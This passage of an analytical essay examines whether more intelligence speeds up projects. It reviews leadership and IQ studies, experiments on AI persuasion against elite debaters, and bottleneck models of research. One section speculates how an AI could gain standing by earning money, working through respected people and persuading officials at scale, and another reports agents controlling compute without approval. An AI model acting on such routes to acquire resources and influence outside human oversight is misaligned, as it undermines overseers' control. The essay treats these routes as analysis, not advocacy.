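Several other people vouched for the findings. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was new and valid, but that his agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that he had been briefed, that it was "a big deal", and that he could not give all the details. These endorsements are weaker evidence than independent discoveries would be, although the British agency may have checked the mathematics itself.

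The companies' own plans are better evidence that the findings are important. Both companies brought forward the replacement of their cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive change they would be unlikely to make for a minor finding. That they found weaknesses separately is also some evidence, but without the dates, outsiders cannot tell how far apart the discoveries were or whether they were the same. However, the British agency kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, and both companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models.

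Relying on trust caused much confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had announced a different, theoretical attack on the newer standards, which cryptographers could examine and independent experts said was impractical. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the secret findings were, and that the price of bitcoin plunged. Prince advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA could be at risk. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a version common in online finance.

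Anthropic and OpenAI had enough standing to get governments to act on a secret discovery. An unknown researcher with the same discovery might have had to publish the method to be believed, which would have helped attackers. The companies could reduce the need for trust by asking outsiders to create a new test key and then breaking it, which would prove the weakness without revealing the method. But this would work only if the attack is fast enough to run, and it would show everyone which algorithm to study.

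## Whether more intelligence makes a better advocate or manager

Mark Oliphant and Bernard Schriever were clever, but so were many of their colleagues who neither persuaded anyone nor managed projects. Comparing many ordinary people is a better way to find out how much intelligence helps with advocacy and project management. Psychologists and economists have done this with managers, employees and inventors. More recently, researchers have also measured how well different AI models change people's minds.

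### Can a manager be too clever?

An average person scores 100 on an IQ test, and about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of that. Those 15 points are one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that leaders can be too intelligent for the group they lead. People will follow someone who solves problems better than they do, but they also have to understand what that person is saying. Simonton assumed that they stop understanding when the gap exceeds about one standard deviation. Members who are cleverer than the leader are a problem too, because they may challenge the leader's decisions. A leader's influence is then the share of the group that is less intelligent but can still follow, minus the share that is more intelligent:

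influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the leader exceeds the group's average, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below z. The formula reaches its maximum at z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2. For office staff with an average IQ of 106, the ideal manager would have an IQ of about 124:

| Manager's IQ | Staff who are less intelligent but can follow | Staff who are more intelligent | Difference |
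|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9 |
| 114 | 38.3% | 29.7% | +8.6 |
| 124 | 30.6% | 11.5% | +19.1 |
| 136 | 13.6% | 2.3% | +11.3 |
| 151 | 2.1% | 0.1% | +2.0 |

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested this prediction on 379 mid-level managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About 2,900 subordinates, peers and bosses rated how the managers led, for example whether they inspired people, set a strategy and helped staff reach their goals. For practical reasons, only 171 of the managers took the 12-minute intelligence test. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The predicted peak of 124 was within the margin of error.

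The evidence that managers' ratings rise with IQ is more convincing than the evidence that ratings fall above an IQ of about 120. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 managers had an IQ above 130. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which has to fall after its peak, so ratings that levelled off above 120 might have produced a similar curve.

Ratings of a manager also differ from the results the manager achieves. A manager can annoy everyone and still finish early, and Trevor Gardner, who got the Atlas missile started, might have done badly on such a questionnaire. Antonakis and colleagues make the same distinction, and suspect that intelligence matters a great deal for objective performance. They cite research on American presidents in which estimated intelligence had a correlation of 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance, even though the brightest presidents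 tended to win their elections by the narrowest margins. But the data covered only 41 presidents, and historians' ratings are opinions too.

According to the theory, a leader's ideal IQ rises with the group's average, so brilliant people can lead well if the group is bright enough. A team of physicists averaging 130 should do best under someone at about 148. John von Neumann's fellow committee members could presumably follow him when he summed up the case for Atlas.

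Simonton also assumed that clever leaders do not simplify what they say, because simplifying would sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. This seems too pessimistic, since Richard Feynman's lecture to the Los Alamos technicians suggests that a clever leader can explain things plainly without losing influence. A chatbot can avoid the problem even more easily, because it talks to people one at a time and can explain the same plan differently to each of them.

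### Higher scores and better careers

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked for a point beyond which intelligence stops helping or starts to do harm, and found none. They used four long-running surveys that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, and compared test scores from youth with later education, work, health and social life. Higher scores went with better outcomes in most cases. On average, a curve explained only about 0.1% more of the variation in outcomes than a straight line.

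This study is much larger than the one on managers, and its outcomes do not depend on what colleagues think. Both findings could still be right, because a very clever manager might be a little hard to understand and still earn more, perhaps by moving to a job with cleverer colleagues. But the surveys measured how people's own lives went, not whether their projects finished sooner. They also provide little evidence about extreme ability, since a representative sample of this size would contain only about 65 people with an IQ above 145.

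In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the intelligence of 59,000 Swedish men at different levels of pay. Intelligence rose with pay among men on normal salaries but levelled off among the highest earners. Keuschnigg points out that the top 1% earn twice as much as the next 2% but are no more intelligent.

This is compatible with the finding that extra intelligence always helps. Suppose each IQ point slightly raises a person's expected salary, but the largest salaries also require a lot of luck or the right family. Clever people will then earn more on average, but the people at the very top will mostly be fairly clever and very lucky. Keuschnigg and colleagues started from theories of this kind, in which social background and early success matter more than ability for reaching the top. If the same is true of advocates and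 managers, people who look at the most successful ones and credit their intelligence will overestimate how much it helped.

### Producers, designers and inventors

None of these studies compares managing with having ideas. The computer games industry allows this comparison, because game credits name the makers and the two jobs have separate titles. A designer thinks of the game and guides the team towards their vision of it. A producer is a project manager who organises the team, allocates its resources and tries to finish on time and within budget.

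Mollick (2011), in *People and Process, Suits and Innovators*, analysed 854 PC games that had earned just over $4 billion in total and involved 537 producers, 739 designers and 395 companies. Many of these people had worked in several teams or companies, so Mollick could estimate how much of a game's success was associated with the individuals and how much with the firm. The analysis controlled for team size, year, genre, the publisher's experience, and whether the game was a sequel or used a licence, such as one from a film.

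| | Share of remaining variation in revenue, all 854 games | Only people who changed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | 22.3% | 24.1% |
| Designers | 7.4% | 6.3% |
| Companies | 21.3% | 15.5% |

Differences between producers explained three times as much variation as differences between designers, and slightly more than differences between companies. Mollick had expected the opposite, because creative ability is thought to vary enormously between people.

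Companies may give their most promising games to their best-regarded producers, who then get credit for the games' success. Mollick replies that designers usually come up with the games, sometimes with producers, so senior executives do not simply hand them out. He adds that companies know less about new arrivals, yet producers mattered just as much among those who changed companies. This reduces the concern, but a producer's reputation can follow them to a new company, which may offer a famous producer a better game.

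The figures probably also understate the value of rare ideas. The average game earned $3.2 million and the best-selling one, *The Sims*, earned $260 million. Mollick used the logarithm of revenue, a sensible statistical choice, so that a few hits would not dominate the results. But on a logarithmic scale, going from $3.2 million to $260 million counts the same as going from about $40,000 to $3.2 million. This method will therefore mostly miss a designer's value if it lies mainly in a small chance of inventing *The Sims*.

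In research on patents, individuals seem to matter even more. *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Cabral, Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues, 2020) estimates from 37 years of American patents that inventors' own abilities were five to ten times as important as their firms' capabilities in explaining how much each inventor produced. The sample covered over 700,000 inventors in 2,500 listed companies, according to NYU Stern, where two of the researchers work. An early conference version, *How Much Do Individuals and Organizations Contribute to Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Hegde and Peeters, 2016), attributed between a quarter and a third of the variation to inventors and 4 to 15% to firms.

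The patent study counts what each inventor produces, while Mollick counts what a whole team sells, so the two results don't show that firms matter in games but hardly at all in technology. A patent mostly records an insight, and an inventor can get one for something that nobody ever builds. Firms and managers probably make more difference to building and selling an invention. Cabral and colleagues found that highly talented inventors tend to join firms with weak capabilities for invention, provided the firms employ other talented inventors. Perhaps good colleagues can make up for a badly run laboratory, at least when the aim is to have ideas.

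### Why variance explained is not time saved

The table would not show that a producer contributes three times as much as a designer even if every figure in it were exact.

One reason is that variance is a squared quantity, so the effect of a better person depends on the square root of the variance. On a game with one producer, replacing an average producer with one who is a standard deviation better raises the logarithm of revenue by about 0.47 standard deviations (the square root of 0.223). The same improvement in a lone designer raises it by about 0.27. The producer's effect is therefore about 1.7 times the designer's, although the ratio of the variances is about three.

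A bigger problem is that these studies compare people who already do the job. If ten projects would each take 36 months without a manager, and ten equally good managers finish them in 24, each manager has saved a year. But the managers explain none of the variation in finishing dates, because every project takes the same time. If the managers instead differ slightly and the projects are otherwise identical, the fastest project might take 23 months and the slowest 25. The managers would then explain all of the variation, although the best is only two months faster than the worst.

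So we can't tell from Mollick's result how much later a game would have come out with a worse producer, or whether the producer was working on the bottleneck. Neither he nor the patent researchers tested anyone's intelligence. Good producers might be cleverer than bad ones, or they might be more patient, better organised or better at telling a designer that something has to be cut.

### Bigger models and better arguments

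AI models make it easier to vary ability while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can give models of different sizes identical instructions and measure how much each one changes people's opinions. Size is only a rough proxy for intelligence, but within a family of models the larger ones are generally more capable.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 short messages on American political issues, written by 24 models, on 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), found that making a model ten times larger added about 2.9 percentage points to the average shift in opinion. Going from 7 billion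 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) would therefore add as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion.

Even this small gain seems to have had little to do with clever argument. The researchers scored each message on whether it was readable, stayed on the subject and argued for the correct side. After they adjusted for these scores, the advantage of larger models was no longer statistically significant. The best models already had perfect scores, so greater size could not raise them further.

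But a 200-word message gives a clever advocate little room to argue. Conversations allow more, and in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 people in Britain. Model size again mattered less than post-training (further training after a model has learned from a large body of text), which raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions, which raised it by up to 27%.

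The preprint *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* describes one kind of post-training. The researchers used tens of thousands of earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the first model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This increased the opinion shift produced by a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, which was at least as good as a much larger commercial model. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add only 1.6 points.

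The most effective instruction was to use a lot of facts and evidence, but it also made some models less truthful. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise, apparently because it ran out of good facts and kept making claims. Lying did not seem to be what persuaded people, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive.

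These experiments suggest that practice and instructions improve an AI advocate more than model size does. They are weaker evidence about the effect of intelligence, because post-training can make a model generally more capable as well as more persuasive. Also, the newest models in the conversations dated from early 2025.

### Newer models against expert humans

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On immigration, conversations with the models raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. The comparison was not quite fair, because a typical conversation had seven turns, whereas the video lasted a minute at most.

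Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. An earlier experiment supports this conclusion, since it used an older model and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and campaign advertisements. But Chen and colleagues' ranking of the models fits less well. Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult exam of expert knowledge, yet it was generally the least persuasive model they tested. They also found that telling the models to use facts made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive and GPT-5 much less so. If a single sentence of instructions can halve a model's effect, the ranking may partly reflect how well the instructions suited each model.

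Intelligence may help more when an advocate has to plan. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used a theory from economics in which the persuader decides how much information to reveal. Telling people part of the truth often works better than telling them everything or nothing. In these interactions, stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 gained substantially more than weaker ones. The persuader's position here is closer to that of an official deciding which report to show a minister first.

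*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI with people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The researchers also ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive, and hired professional canvassers who had experience of thousands of conversations.

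| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tenth from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

The debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to be statistically significant.

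The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. So in this experiment, the AI beat the world's best debaters mainly by saying more in the same time. A mind no better than the debaters at choosing arguments could have done the same by writing much faster.

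Even the human persuaders differed less than one might expect. When the researchers estimated each person's effect separately, the best of the 275 reached 9.9 points. Some were evidently better than others, but none resembled the brilliant advocate of popular history, who wins over anyone willing to listen. Such people may exist but not have taken part. Part of their talent may also be knowing whom to talk to, and the persuaders in these experiments could not choose.

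### From a survey to a minister

The AI also outperformed the canvassers when real money was involved. In a separate experiment, people who had earned a £1 bonus could give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised an extra 7 pence per person and the AI an extra 21 pence. The effect therefore extends beyond answers on a questionnaire, but these sums are far smaller than the budget of a missile programme.

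Ministers differ from survey participants in ways that seem to matter. The participants were paid and typically stayed for 14 minutes, while it took ten weeks to get a meeting with Roosevelt to present Albert Einstein's letter. A minister usually has advisers who can check what an advocate says, so an advocate who makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour gives them 37 chances to find a mistake. The participants had no such help, and Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how far participants thought the persuader had made things up.

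The facts that would change an official's mind may also be unknown. The Air Ministry wanted to know whether anyone could build a good enough compressor, and an advocate could not have answered that by writing faster.

The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A large project needs political support for years, but a minister's decision can outlast the minister's enthusiasm once there is a signed order and a budget. An advocate may only need to keep the minister convinced until then.

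Few studies of AI persuasion have examined situations like this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly concerned public policy and used participants in the United States and Britain. Hackenburg and colleagues add that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than debaters. Their persuaders also argued only by text. Oliphant, by contrast, had worked in Ernest Lawrence's field for years before he went to see him, and could expect Lawrence to listen.

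An AI may not need a meeting to influence a minister's decision, however. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, presumably including ministers' advisers. An adviser who asks a chatbot to summarise two competing proposals gives it a chance to influence the decision.

### AI systems as managers

The mathematics and cryptography results of 2026 give some idea of how well AI systems manage projects. People at both OpenAI and Anthropic still did much of the managing.

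AI took over one managerial job at OpenAI, passing useful ideas between groups of agents. In a human laboratory, this job takes up much of a manager's week. With thousands of agents working at once, no person could have read enough of their messages to do it.

In other respects, copies of a model are easier to manage than people. The copies have no careers to protect, whereas Schriever's contractors and reviewers had interests of their own. Copies can also start on a new problem immediately. Because they all have the same ability, Simonton's comprehension gap should not arise between them.

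For an AI in charge of people, Simonton's formula predicts almost no influence, because hardly anyone on the staff would be within one standard deviation of it in intelligence. The persuasion experiments cast doubt on this. People who talked to the AI about donating evidently understood it, since they rated it as more empathetic than the human canvassers and said it had taught them more. But the conversations lasted only ten minutes, and unlike a manager, the AI never had to tell people that their budget was going to someone else.

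The clearest management failure in these projects was an error of judgement by one of the agents working on HAWK, which dismissed the idea behind the successful attack. A manager who accepted that verdict would have closed the project even though the answer was already in its notes.

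## How far faster thinking can speed up a whole project

If a machine did all of a project's thinking in an instant, the project would still take as long as its other steps. Computer scientists call a version of this Amdahl's law. If a programmer can shorten only half of a program's running time, the program will never run more than twice as fast. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has extended the idea to research, where a laboratory can also move money from one task to another.

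### Jones's model

Jones divides research into many tasks. People can do any of them and machines can do some, where "machines" include microscopes and telescopes as well as AI. Three quantities then determine how much better machines speed up a field: the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The strength of the bottlenecks is a number θ (theta), which enters the formula like this:

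rate of progress ∝ [average over all tasks of (task output)^θ]^(1/θ)

If θ were 1, this would be an ordinary average, and a surplus on one task would make up for a shortage on another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the slowest task matters.

Jones assumes that θ is negative, based on an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. That study estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it negative in every one, with a median of about −1. The study compared different combinations of people, so its estimate may not apply to AI.

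Now take a laboratory that uses machines for half its tasks and gets the same output per dollar from machines and people. It will spend half its budget on each. If the machines become infinitely productive, their half of the work costs nothing, and the laboratory can spend the whole budget on people, who then get through twice as much. Under the strictest bottlenecks progress therefore doubles. At θ = −1 it quadruples, because the unlimited output of the machines doubles the harmonic mean a second time. In general:

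greatest possible speed-up = (1 − s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here s is the machines' share of spending, which equals their share of tasks as long as machines and people are equally cost-effective. Under the strictest bottlenecks b is 1 and the limit is 1/(1 − s). At θ = −1, b is one half and the limit is the square of that. Jones also gives a formula for finite improvements, which fills in the middle columns of this table:

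| Tasks done by machines | Bottlenecks | Machines 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Strictest | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Half | θ = −1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Nine tenths | Strictest | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Nine tenths | θ = −1 | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |

When machines do half the tasks, making them more than 100 times as productive hardly helps. Giving them more of the tasks has a large effect, and Jones concludes that this matters more than making them exceptionally good at a few.

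Real laboratories do not start from equal cost-effectiveness. Jones takes machines to be about a third of research spending, which at θ = −1 limits the speedup to 2.25 times. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, because it cannot replace equipment such as a particle accelerator, the limit would be 1.44 times. If AI did all of the machines' tasks and nine tenths of the tasks that people do now, and was infinitely good at them, the limit would rise to 225 times. A tenfold speedup, roughly what the Industrial Revolution did to economic growth, would require AI to take over about half of people's research tasks, however capable it was.

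Jones uses economics to illustrate how bottlenecks limit progress. A computer does in a minute a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy thousands of times faster than they used to. This is a fair point about faster calculation, but it applies less to AI that can also choose the question, write the program and interpret the answer, because Jones's own model implies that taking over many tasks is very different from taking over one.

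### Waiting, refusals and the atomic bomb

The speed-ups in the table depend partly on using the money saved by faster thinking to pay for more work on the remaining tasks. A laboratory can hire twice as many technicians, but Vannevar Bush could not have used savings from faster physics to buy more of President Roosevelt's time. If the people doing the remaining tasks cannot do any more than before, the limit for a half share falls from 4 to 2 at θ = −1. Under the strictest bottlenecks it falls from 2 to 1, which means no speed-up.

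The model also has no term for waiting. Every task in it produces more if the laboratory spends more, but a larger budget doesn't shorten the time a mouse takes to grow old.

Refusals are harder to fit into the model. Jones mentions approval from the US Census Bureau as a step in some economics projects, so permission can count as a task. A refusal could then be represented as a task with no output, which stops progress whenever θ is zero or less. That seems right for Frank Whittle in 1930. But an inventor wants to know how long a refusal will last and what would end it, and the model cannot show either.

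For a single project, adding up the durations of its steps is cruder but deals with waiting better. Of the 79 months between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, one can remove the periods that faster thinking or easier persuasion might have saved and leave the rest alone:

| What takes no time | Months left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a realistic idea of a bomb's size | 74 | 1.07 |
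| That, and persuading Roosevelt in 1941 | 71 | 1.1 |
| Everything before Roosevelt's approval | 45 | 1.8 |
| Everything before Leslie Groves's appointment | 34 | 2.3 |
| Everything before Groves, and half the time after it | 17 | 4.6 |

A physicist who thought a thousand times faster would have done better than the first row, because some of the British work in 1940 and 1941 was done on paper. But they could hardly have reached the third row, because the measurements needed a cyclotron and some uranium. Going beyond the fourth row would have required building the plants faster.

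In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast, with about 200 days between the discovery of fission and the first atomic bomb test. They use this to illustrate the pace of change and do not claim that anyone could have built the plants so quickly. On the actual dates, a tenfold speed-up would have left eight months between the discovery and the test. Even if everything before Groves's appointment had been instantaneous, he would have had to finish in less than a quarter of the time he took.

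How much time immediate backing would save depends heavily on the project. Whittle's jet engine took 172 months to get from patent application to the RAF's first jet fighters, and he had no financial backing for the first 74. Immediate backing would have made the project at most 1.8 times as fast, and probably less, because the metals available in 1930 were worse than later ones. Immediate agreement from Roosevelt in July 1941 would have saved the atomic bomb project three of its 79 months.

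Adding up durations also has a serious flaw, because it keeps the list of steps fixed when an insight can change it. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, for example, replaced one kind of bomb with another that needed far less material. No calculation based on the old list can show how much time such an insight saves.

### Arguments that the limit is low

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. Konrad Kording, who works on AI, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, wanted to turn the quarrel between their fields into a disagreement about measurable quantities. They divide production into a physical part, which changes the world, and an intelligence part, which makes the physical work efficient and consists of everything that somebody could do remotely. A restaurant, for example, still needs somebody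 to cook, however good its recipes become.

If the two parts complement each other in this way, the benefit of extra intelligence levels off. With equal weights and θ = −1, unlimited intelligence combined with the same amount of physical work would only double output, the same factor of two as for the laboratory that could not hire anyone else.

Kording and Marinescu define physical work broadly enough to include surgery, classroom teaching and live advocacy in court, which take plenty of thought but require someone to be physically present. They do not discuss a person's standing, but Mark Oliphant's visit to Ernest Lawrence would presumably also count as physical work.

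The weak point in the paper's argument is the number it uses for how easily intelligence can replace physical work. That number comes from studies of how factories substitute machines for workers, because nobody has measured the quantity itself. The paper concludes that the benefits of intelligence level off, but acknowledges that they need not if technology gradually turns physical tasks into virtual ones, for example by replacing a wind tunnel with a simulation.

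In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and the need to make sure that a drug is safe.

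They also see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This supports the idea that AI still does too few of the tasks in Jones's model, but such results date quickly, and the group plans to repeat the test with newer models.

Kapoor and colleagues do not think the limits are permanent. They complain that people who point out how slow trials are tend not to ask whether trials could be faster, perhaps by testing drugs partly in computer simulations. The Atlas missile programme is some reason for optimism, since its managers got industrial contracts approved nearly six times as fast with people who were no cleverer than before.

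### Arguments that the limit is high

Dario Amodei agrees that other factors will limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that intelligence will increasingly find ways around them, even if some never disappear. He predicts that AI could achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have done in fifty to a hundred. This speed-up of about ten times already reflects a large reduction for the other limits, since one would expect far more from millions of AI copies that each think ten to a hundred times faster than a person.

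Clinical trials are his best example too. He thinks they take so long partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than the old ones, and he points out that the covid vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in about nine months. Statistical theory supports this. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect it is designed to detect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. A cleverer chemist could therefore shorten a trial by designing a more effective drug, without any change in the rules.

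This would not help with side effects that take five years to appear. Governments also paid for the vaccines in advance, and the pandemic quickly infected people in the trials, so the vaccines were developed quickly only partly because they worked well.

Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's essay as an example of the belief that superintelligence will remove institutional obstacles. That is a little unfair, because the essay lists laws and human habits among the limits it discusses. The disagreement seems to be over who will remove the obstacles. Amodei expects much of the help to come from the AI itself, while Kapoor and colleagues think people will have to reform the institutions.

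MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on the amount of thinking. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Running an AI model of a given ability becomes roughly ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available to run such models grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI researchers that companies could run grows about 25-fold a year. Even if that growth slowed to fivefold a year once AI matched all human researchers, research effort would increase ten-million-fold over the following decade.

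They then ask how much effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. Their model, which allows for ideas becoming harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work, gives about 600 times as much. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten because experiments and equipment will slow things down. The result, 10,000, is still only a thousandth of the ten million they expect.

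Jones would object to the multiplication by ten. It assumes that a shortage of experiments only increases the amount of thinking that progress requires, so that enough extra thinking can make up for it. In Jones's formula, a shortage of anything that machines cannot do sets a ceiling on the speedup, and past a certain point more thinking doesn't help. If the ceiling is a fourfold speedup, a century of progress takes at least 25 years whether research effort grows a thousandfold or ten-million-fold.

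MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that thinking can replace much experimentation. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, simulate instead of testing, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing and designing the most useful experiments. Companies would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories, and eventually robots to work in them. All this would raise the share of tasks that machines do, which Jones says is needed. So the two sides disagree less about the economics than about how quickly that share will rise and how close to 100% it will get.

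MacAskill and Moorhouse say that overall progress is the average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a complete lack of progress in medicine. But Jones thinks slow fields count for more than this, because bottlenecks apply a second time when the results of different fields come together in the economy.

Each may be right about a different goal. If the goal is as many discoveries as possible, fast progress in mathematics can make up for slow progress in medicine. But a person who wants to live to 120 needs progress against cancer, heart disease and dementia, because any one of them can be fatal. Most technology projects are like the second case. In 1945, for example, progress in mathematics could not have made up for a lack of plutonium.

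Jones points out that even a low limit could matter a great deal. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people would be about 50 times richer after 150 years, rather than about 15 times richer.

### How an AI might gain standing or avoid needing it

Faster thinking does not shorten some steps in a project, such as waiting for someone with authority to agree. An AI lacks reputation and official position, but it might get around this in several ways.

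Money is the simplest way to avoid waiting for other people. If Whittle had been rich, he could have hired his own staff in 1937 and ignored the Air Ministry for two years. An AI that earned money by trading or selling software could hire contractors and rent laboratories in the same way, although a person or company would have to own the money for it. But Bruno Augenstein could not have bought secret data on warheads, and a company can't buy approval for a drug. Some projects, such as the Manhattan Project, are too big for anyone but a government.

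An AI could also work through people who already have standing, as Leo Szilard did when Albert Einstein signed his letter. This is already routine in mathematics, where human authors put their names to ideas that came from a model. It works less well when the person representing the AI has to answer questions. A general who presents an AI's plan to a minister has to understand the plan, or at least trust it, and can attend only so many meetings a day. Szilard also found that a famous name may not be enough by itself.

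Results that anyone can check reduce the need for either. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme within a day because they could test the attack on it themselves. Such checks may become very important in software and mathematics, but many disputes, like the one over Whittle's compressor, are about something that does not exist yet. A good enough simulation might have settled the compressor dispute if the officials had trusted it.

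People can also give an AI authority. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents at the company control part of its computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. The agents no longer need anyone's approval for those experiments, so they don't have to wait for a manager to be at work. The company has not said how large their share of the budget is, and it could presumably take it back at any time. *Deepmind* (Schock, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the work on Gemini, thinks no benchmark will ever show that AI has become generally intelligent. He would judge it by whether people leave decisions to AI products. By that test, an AI would have to be trusted to count as intelligent, although a person can be intelligent without being trusted.

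The last route is persuasion. AI already changes more minds in text conversations than elite debaters do, though mostly by saying more in the same time. It can also talk to everybody at once, an advantage the experiments did not test. Bernard Schriever needed the agreement of dozens of offices, and an AI could have argued with all of them on the same afternoon, answering each office's own objections. That might have saved some time, but an office that reviews proposals once a month will keep to that schedule, and some officials object because it is their job. Schriever did better by getting his superiors to abolish most of the reviews.

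These routes work better together. An AI might use checkable results to attract money, use the money to hire respected people, and rely on their reputations to win a limited office. Szilard, Oliphant and Trevor Gardner each combined similar routes by drawing on other people's authority. This took them months or years, partly because each step required meetings and travel. An AI could prepare every step much faster, but it would still have to wait for people to reply.

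### Evidence from 2026

AI companies are a good place to look for a speed-up, because their research is mostly software and they can give their own models whatever authority they like. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had automated parts of the company's AI research, with people still involved, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google attributed the model's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment.

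The details are quite consistent with a bottleneck. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If writing code used to take a quarter of the time needed to develop a new model, doing it instantly would make the whole process only a third faster, and the time people spend guiding the AI would reduce that gain.

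On 29 November Kavukcuoglu was more enthusiastic, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent progress and faster schedule. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. But Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and only days earlier he had said on the company's podcast that full self-improvement was still far away.

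His remarks and the October report can both be true. If each new model is harder to build than the last, AI could be doing a large part of the extra work while the overall pace stays the same. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, though few large organisations change that fast. Release frequency is weak evidence in any case, because a company can divide the same progress into four products. A company also has some reason to play down self-improvement in a safety report, since regulators worry about it, and to play it up in an interview with a financial newspaper. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from an assessment of the whole research process.

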